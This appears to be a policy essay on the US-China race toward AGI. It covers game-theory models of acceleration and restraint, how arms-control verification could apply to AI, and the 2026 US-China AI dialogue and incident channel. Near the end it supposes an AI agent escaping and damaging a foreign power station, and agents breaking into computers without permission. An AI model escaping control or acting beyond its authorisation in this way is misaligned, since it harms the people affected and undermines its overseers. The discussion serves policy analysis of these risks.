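*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which puts speed ahead of safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country causes both to suffer a loss c, from dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

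A country that accelerates alone therefore improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and becomes a coordination game, in which mutual caution is stable, if c is larger. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and the cautious country would have a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone then gains 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the shared danger costs 5, both countries race. If it costs 20, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

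The two models differ on how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of being first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would bring such a high risk of war, loss of control and tyranny at home that nobody should want to start one. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open, despite their paper's title. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody knows yet. It is also harder to settle than it looks, because a decisive military advantage would make the benefit of being first enormous, and restraint would then be stable only if the danger were enormous too.

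A national project could make acceleration more effective. If concentrating a country's chips and researchers cut the cautious rival's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the gain from accelerating alone would double to 24. That gain would exceed the danger of 20, so two countries that could have trusted each other would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Repeating the choice helps if careful development yields more in the meantime and AGI still seems distant. In the example with a danger of 5, careful development has to yield only about 0.4 more per round if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is 5%, but 7 more if the chance is 50%. So an agreement would be easiest to keep well before anyone was close to AGI.

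*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches gloomier conclusions. In its simplest game, the US and China end up sabotaging each other, and repeating the game makes competition worse. But it also finds that cooperation may become possible once the players consider shared dangers that build up. All three models therefore give the two governments a reason to compare their estimates of the danger, since an agreement depends on both taking it seriously.

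### What verification would have to detect

An inspector's job depends on what the US and China have agreed. If they have banned superintelligence, inspectors must find any large undeclared data centres and check that the declared ones aren't running forbidden training or automated research. If they have agreed to restraint, China must know that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that the US has no powerful systems hidden elsewhere. An agreement to avoid acceleration, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, would be harder still to check, because inspectors would have to notice that a laboratory had moved staff and computing power from safety work to faster development.

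Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence, since satellites can already see the largest data centres, and auditors, whistleblowers and mechanisms built into the chips could provide the rest of the evidence needed. They also suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without learning about the military ones.

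Washington could make a project easier to inspect by running it as a civilian project on its own site, rather than having it share buildings, staff and networks with the Pentagon. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, as Mazarr advises, would protect them from attack but make inspectors more likely to miss some. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

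Even a flawless inspection can establish only how a model behaves at the time. Someone could later alter the weights of a model that refuses dangerous requests, so Patell and Guest think the US might have to show continually that nobody has changed it. They describe the technology needed for this as relatively undeveloped.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about shared dangers, but not about limits on a race. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level near San Francisco in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" saw any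 American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In the RAND model's terms, both governments had raised their estimates of c.

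On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited the White House, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. China confirmed the agreement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, as it does in the title of the Genesis announcement, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

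Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, that he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. But at the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

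A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow if an AI agent broke into computers in either country without permission. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

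A communication channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power station, Beijing might take it for an attack and retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington would offer another explanation, though Beijing might not believe it without evidence. China wouldn't learn through the channel how close the US was to superintelligence or how the US intended to use it.

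Triolo told VOA that before the US and China could share reports of serious AI incidents, each would have to require its leading AI companies to report them domestically. A classified national project might be exempt from such rules, and its managers would be reluctant to tell a rival about accidents that revealed what their AI could do. Washington could include the project in the rules from the start. Otherwise the channel for sharing reports would cover the companies but not the programme China had most reason to worry about.
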